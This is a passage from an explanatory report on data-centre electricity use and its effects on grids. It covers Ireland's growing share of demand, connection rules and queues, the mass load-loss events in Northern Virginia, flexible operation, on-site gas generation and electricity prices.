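| 2015 | 1,240 | 23,360 | 5% |
| 2016 | 1,482 | 23,874 | 6% |
| 2017 | 1,762 | 23,963 | 7% |
| 2018 | 2,182 | 24,548 | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,490 | 24,015 | 9% |
| 2020 | 3,030 | 24,025 | 11% |
| 2021 | 4,012 | 24,493 | 14% |
| 2022 | 5,273 | 24,551 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,339 | 24,242 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,973 | 24,930 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | 25,324 | 23% |

Data centres' electricity use in Ireland grew more than sixfold in ten years, while all other customers' use grew by 8%. Data centres now use more electricity than Ireland's urban households, which account for 18% of the total. The IEA's 2025 report put data centres' share at around 20%, slightly below the metered figure. The European average is just under 2%.

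"Metered" means that the electricity passed through a meter on the mains network, so the figures would not include power that a data centre generates for itself. According to the CSO's *Background Notes*, the meter records do not identify data centres, so statisticians searched about 2.6 million meters for them. They looked for the names of known operators, checked customers in particular business parks and examined every meter that recorded more than 1 GWh a year. There is no agreed definition of a data centre, and separating a company's servers from its offices takes some judgement. The search can also miss a new site that uses little power at first. These errors are probably small, because a few large sites account for most of the consumption.

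### A small country with a large cluster

Ireland's share is high mainly because the country uses so little electricity. Its data centres used 7.7 TWh in 2025, out of a national total of 33 TWh. EPRI estimated that Virginia's data centres used more than four times as much in 2023. In Japan, which uses a little over 900 TWh a year, 7.7 TWh would be less than 1% of consumption.

Dublin is also one of the world's ten largest data centre clusters on the IEA's map. Ireland's peak demand in 2024 was only about 6 GW, so a cluster that would hardly show in a large country's statistics stands out there. Northern Ireland, which shares an electricity market with the Republic, has no data centres on its transmission grid.

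Data centres accounted for 85% of the growth in Ireland's electricity demand between 2015 and 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), the country's energy regulator. Their share was this high because other demand was almost flat. Other customers have since begun to use more, and the CSO's figures imply that data centres accounted for about 55% of growth from 2023 to 2025.

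The latest official forecast is the *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026–2035* by EirGrid and SONI, which run the transmission grids in the Republic and Northern Ireland. In its median scenario, data centres and other large new technology sites use 32% of the Republic's electricity by 2030. That figure is not directly comparable with the CSO's 23%, because it includes technology sites other than data centres and is a share of a total that includes grid losses.

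These sites had a demand of 959 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in 2024, which is forecast to reach 1,870 MVA in 2035, with a range from 1,402 to 2,183. Grid operators use this unit for connections, and for a data centre one MVA is close to a megawatt. All of the forecast growth comes from projects that already have a connection agreement, so new contracts would add to it. Nearly all of the growth is around Dublin.

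EirGrid and SONI also expect the Republic to miss its reliability standard from 2026 to 2028. The standard allows for three hours a year in which supply is expected to fall short of demand. Data centres are only part of the reason, as old power plants are also closing, new ones are late, and an undersea cable to France will not be ready until 2028. From 2029 the operators' basic assessment shows a surplus, but the more cautious one, which they prefer, still shows a shortfall of 200 to 400 MW.

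### Whether Dublin is closed until 2030

A table of connection queues in the IEA's 2025 report describes new data-centre connections in Dublin as "paused until 2030". The IEA took this from a newspaper article about remarks by Eamon Ryan, then the minister responsible for energy, but the regulator's rules were different.

In November 2021 the CRU told grid operators to offer data centres connections only when consistent with the needs of the electricity system. One criterion was whether the applicant could provide its own generation or storage equal to its demand. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate, but according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, the conditions amounted to one in practice. The grid operators' records show that by June 2025 only one new data centre had obtained a contract under the 2021 rules.

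A new policy replaced those rules in December 2025 and applies to every new application (Arthur Cox, *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland*, 2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main criteria for sites above 10 MVA. The developer must provide new generation that can run on demand, on or near the site, and new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of the data centre's annual use. Grid operators also consider the site's location. According to the industry association EAI (2026), storage can count towards the first requirement. The plant or battery must at least match the site's maximum import from the grid and is expected to sell into the electricity market.

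The IEA's entry was therefore a fair description of practice in early 2025, but it was wrong about the rules and is now out of date. The IEA's 2026 update describes Ireland's policy as conditional. The new conditions address the national shortage of generation more directly than the limited capacity of the lines into Dublin. A plant that sells into the market will tend to run when national prices are high, which may not be when those lines are full.

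### How queues form

Developers can build a data centre in two to three years, according to the IEA's 2025 report, or one to two years, according to its 2026 update. A new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies, so if a developer applies for power when construction begins, the building can be ready years before the line. A queue forms as others apply in the meantime.

| Place | Reported wait for a connection | Where the IEA got the figure |
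|---|---|---|
| United States | 1–3 years | US Department of Energy |
| Northern Virginia | Up to 7 years | Trade press |
| United Kingdom | 5–7 years | Trade press |
| Germany | Up to 7 years | Trade press |
| Netherlands | Up to 10 years | Trade press |
| Kanto (the Tokyo region) | More than 5 years | IEA survey |
| Spain | 3–5 years | IEA survey |
| Malaysia | Under 3 years | IEA survey |

The IEA calls these average waits, but several are maximums, so the table is a better guide to which places have long queues than to how long a given project will wait.

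Speculative applications make the queues longer. A developer who does not know which grid operator will respond first can apply in several places and build in only one. As waits grow, other developers have more reason to apply early, including for projects they may never build. A grid operator that assumes every project will go ahead will build too much, and other customers usually pay part of the cost. The IEA cites an estimate by the EU's agency for energy regulators that overestimating demand by 10% raises total grid costs by 10%. The IEA recommends requiring applicants to pay deposits and meet construction milestones to keep their place.

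Real projects tie up spare capacity too. Once a grid operator has promised capacity to a customer, the operator cannot sell that capacity to anyone else, even if the customer doesn't use it. The IEA cites EPRI data from 2026 in which hyperscale sites used, on average, 75% of their connection capacity and smaller colocation sites 57%. In Ireland, data centres and other new technology sites have contracts for about 2,400 MVA, but their 2024 demand was only 40% of that. Some of those sites are still filling up, and others have yet to open.

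### Moratoriums and the estimate of delays

According to the IEA, Amsterdam, Dublin, Santa Clara in California and Singapore have temporarily restricted new data centres, although Dublin's restriction took the form described above. A pause gives the grid operator time to sort through applications and add capacity. Singapore stopped approving new projects in 2019 and has since invited developers to compete for shares of 200 MW.

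Data centres that are already connected to the grid can keep growing during a pause on new connections. Ireland's data centres used 91% more electricity in 2025 than in 2021, the year the strict conditions began, because companies kept adding servers under older contracts. A city that waits until its grid is full before pausing connections may already have agreed to years of further growth.

The IEA estimates that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity that companies plan to build worldwide by 2030. It looked at where the planned sites are and compared grid congestion, connection rules and waiting times in those places. It modelled several scenarios, but the report gives a single rounded result and no estimate of how long the delays would last.

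In the Base Case, installed capacity grows by about 129 GW between 2024 and 2030, so a fifth would be roughly 26 GW. If none of that capacity opened by 2030, data centres would use about 110 TWh less that year at the usual load factor. This is an upper limit, since many delayed sites would open before then and the Base Case already allows for some bottlenecks.

### When many data centres leave the grid at once

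Clusters also create the risk of suddenly losing a large block of demand, which would leave too much generation on the system and push up both frequency and voltage. Grid operators have long planned for the sudden failure of a large power plant, but they have less experience with this kind of loss.

This happened in Northern Virginia at about 7 pm on 10 July 2024. The *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids, reports that a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a short circuit. Equipment at both ends automatically reconnected the damaged line several times, resulting in six faults in 82 seconds. The protection system correctly cleared each fault within 66 milliseconds, but each time the local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

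Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage drops, and most can return to the grid once the voltage recovers. Many also have controls that count disturbances. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The first three faults came within 16 seconds. At the third, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all of it from data centres.

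The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and settled within about four minutes. Voltage rose to 7% above its nominal level, and operators brought it down by switching off equipment that raises it. NERC concluded that the event caused no significant operating problems but that the risk would grow with the number of data centres.

A much larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when another 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data centres left the grid. The voltage then rose enough to disconnect a second group of 1,099 MW. PJM's preliminary figure for the overall loss is about 3,800 MW, nearly 4% of demand across its region and slightly less than the sum of the two groups. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the standards allow 30.

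These events are large because the data centres are close together. A short circuit lowers the voltage mainly in the area around it, so the same sites spread across several states would not all have reacted. PJM staff think the data centres' protection settings are too sensitive, and owners could change them without waiting for new power lines. Six days before the July event, the US energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to write the first binding standards for such sites by the end of 2026. Rules on staying connected through a brief voltage drop will come later, probably in 2027.

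### Whether flexible operation would help

Backup power could also relieve the grid if data centres used it by arrangement. The IEA's 2025 report found that the existing US electricity system could absorb up to 70 GW of new data centres if they reduced their use of the grid for about 88 hours a year, or 1% of the time. That would cover all the commercial data centres in the Base Case to 2035. In China, about 20 hours a year would be enough.

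Over a year, a data centre would have to replace or postpone only about 0.3% of its grid electricity. Periods of grid stress would last three to five hours on average, and in half of those hours the grid could still supply about four-fifths of the site's usual power.

But the IEA tested only whether new data centres would raise the whole system's peak demand, using the 100 most demanding hours in ten years of weather. A local line can be full at other times. Suppose a substation can deliver 1,000 MW and existing data centres constantly draw 900 MW from it. A new 300 MW site would overload it by 200 MW in every hour of the year, even if the wider system had spare capacity. Flexible operation works best where demand rises and falls, but data centres' demand is fairly steady, so the busiest clusters may have the fewest hours with spare capacity.

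The 70 GW is best read as an estimate of how much data centre capacity the power plants could support, assuming the lines can carry the electricity. The IEA notes that stronger grids are still needed. To judge a particular site, a grid operator would need hourly data for the lines that serve it. The operator could then offer a faster connection on condition that the site cuts its use whenever those lines are full.

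Data centres would also have to agree to do this, and few have. In Ireland, only a small number can reduce their demand when the operator asks, and EirGrid and SONI do not count on them when assessing future supply. Colocation companies often do not control their tenants' computing. AI servers are so expensive that owners want them busy all the time. The IEA estimates that buying extra servers so that work can move to other hours would cost about $700 per megawatt-hour shifted, while a frequently used battery could shift the same amount for under $100. Batteries are the more realistic option for short periods, but they cannot solve a constraint that lasts all day.

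### Generating power on site

Some US developers plan to avoid the queue by burning gas on site. The IEA used satellite images to track 50 GW of these projects and found that 75% had not begun construction by February 2026, down from nearly 90% a year earlier. It expects between 15 and 27 GW to be operating worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States.

Powering a data centre with its own gas turbines is expensive because it needs spare turbines to be reliable enough. A gas turbine is available 85% to 95% of the time, while data centres typically aim for at least 99.999%, which allows about five minutes without power a year. A 1 GW site without a grid connection therefore needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. With turbines at the lower end of that availability range, the electricity would cost $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour, compared with as little as $60 from the grid for large industrial customers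 in Texas and Louisiana. New turbines can take five years to arrive, which may be as long as the wait for a grid connection.

Ireland's new rule is less demanding in this respect. Data centres there keep their grid connection, so they do not need spare turbines to cover every failure, and they can sell power. But developers still have to pay for a plant or battery as large as their connection.

### When data centres raise prices

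Power plants and grids cost about the same to own however much customers use them. According to the IEA, recovering the investment in them accounts for 40% to 60% of total system costs. New demand can therefore raise or lower the price per unit. Suppose a system has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so its fixed cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. If data centres buy another 2 TWh and the system needs no new equipment, that falls to about $83. If they require new plants and lines that cost $300 million a year, it rises to about $108.

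The second case is more likely in a crowded cluster. Data centres' steady demand helps spread fixed costs, but data centres often reserve more capacity than they use, which leads utilities to build too much. They can also arrive faster than new supply. In PJM's region, the price that power plants receive for being available reached its cap in the two latest auctions, and the market's independent monitor named expected data-centre demand as a key cause. Delays in connecting new power plants and changes to the auction rules also contributed.

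The IEA found no clear relationship between growth in electricity demand and changes in retail prices across US states, EU countries and a few Asian markets from 2019 to 2024. This is weak evidence about data centre clusters because the comparison does not adjust for fuel costs or taxes, and a state or national average can hide a local increase. In Texas, electricity prices for future delivery are fairly flat to 2030, which suggests that traders expect new supply to keep up with demand.

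Local residents can also stop a project that has secured its power. The IEA cites a count of 20 US projects, worth $98 billion, that opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. It adds that growing local opposition could affect the tax exemptions and other incentives governments offer data centres.
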